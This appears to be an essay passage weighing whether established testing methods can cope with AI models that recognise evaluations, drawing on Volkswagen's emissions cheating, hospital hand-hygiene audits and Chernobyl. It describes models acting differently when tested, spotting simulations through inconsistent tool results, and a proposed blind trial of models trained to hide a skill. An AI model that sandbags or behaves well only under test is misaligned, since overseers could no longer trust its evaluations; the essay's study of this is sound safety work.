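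The closest precedent is Volkswagen's emissions software. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and the length of the run. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015. Repeating the official test would have given the same good result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure emissions while driving cars on ordinary roads.

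The Volkswagen case supports Kroll and colleagues, because measuring a product in use, an established remedy, worked even though the product recognised its test. But Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written code to recognise one fixed test procedure, so investigators could look for that code. Nobody programs evaluation awareness into a model, and it has tended to increase from one generation of models to the next.

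People also behave differently when someone is watching. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues reported in 2014 that staff at a Canadian hospital used hand-hygiene dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight, as measured by electronic counters in the dispensers. A less conspicuous instrument was enough to deal with this, without a new science of safety. AI evaluators can similarly study real conversations, or simulate use from them as Williams and colleagues did. OpenAI warns that a model can recognize even these simulations as tests when the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

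The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 happened during a safety test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Kroll and colleagues describe how officials delayed the test for many hours to keep electricity flowing to factories, which left the late shift's operators with a reactor in a hazardous state that they didn't recognise. The paper goes too far in saying that investigators found no departure from procedure. A 1992 review for the International Atomic Energy Agency put more blame on the reactor's design than earlier accounts had, but still found that the operators had run it with too few control rods in the core.

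Chernobyl is a strong precedent for analysing a test's hazards before running it. It has no bearing on evaluation awareness, because the reactor would have behaved the same way if nobody had called the procedure a test.

The precedents support Kroll and colleagues on most everyday harms, where developers can watch what happens in use and correct it. They help less with disasters that must not happen even once. Regulators could measure Volkswagen's cars on the road and order a recall. Developers can't release a model to find out whether it will help someone cause mass casualties, so they have to rely on tests that the model may recognise. Older industries such as nuclear power also have to prevent accidents without waiting to observe them, but reactors don't get better at recognising inspections, as models may with tests.

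Evaluators could settle much of this disagreement by continuing to compare forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour over several generations of models, as Williams and colleagues did for three releases. If more realistic tests and better monitoring kept the errors small, the established methods would be good enough for common misbehaviour. If the errors grew as models became more capable, or changed direction unpredictably from one model to the next, the case for new methods would be much stronger.

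Rare and catastrophic behaviour needs a different trial. One team could train several models to hide a harmless but difficult skill during tests and leave several others unchanged. A second team, which didn't know which models were which, would try to identify those hiding the skill with the methods developers use before a release. If the second team regularly missed them, developers would have little reason to trust a test in which no dangerous ability appeared.
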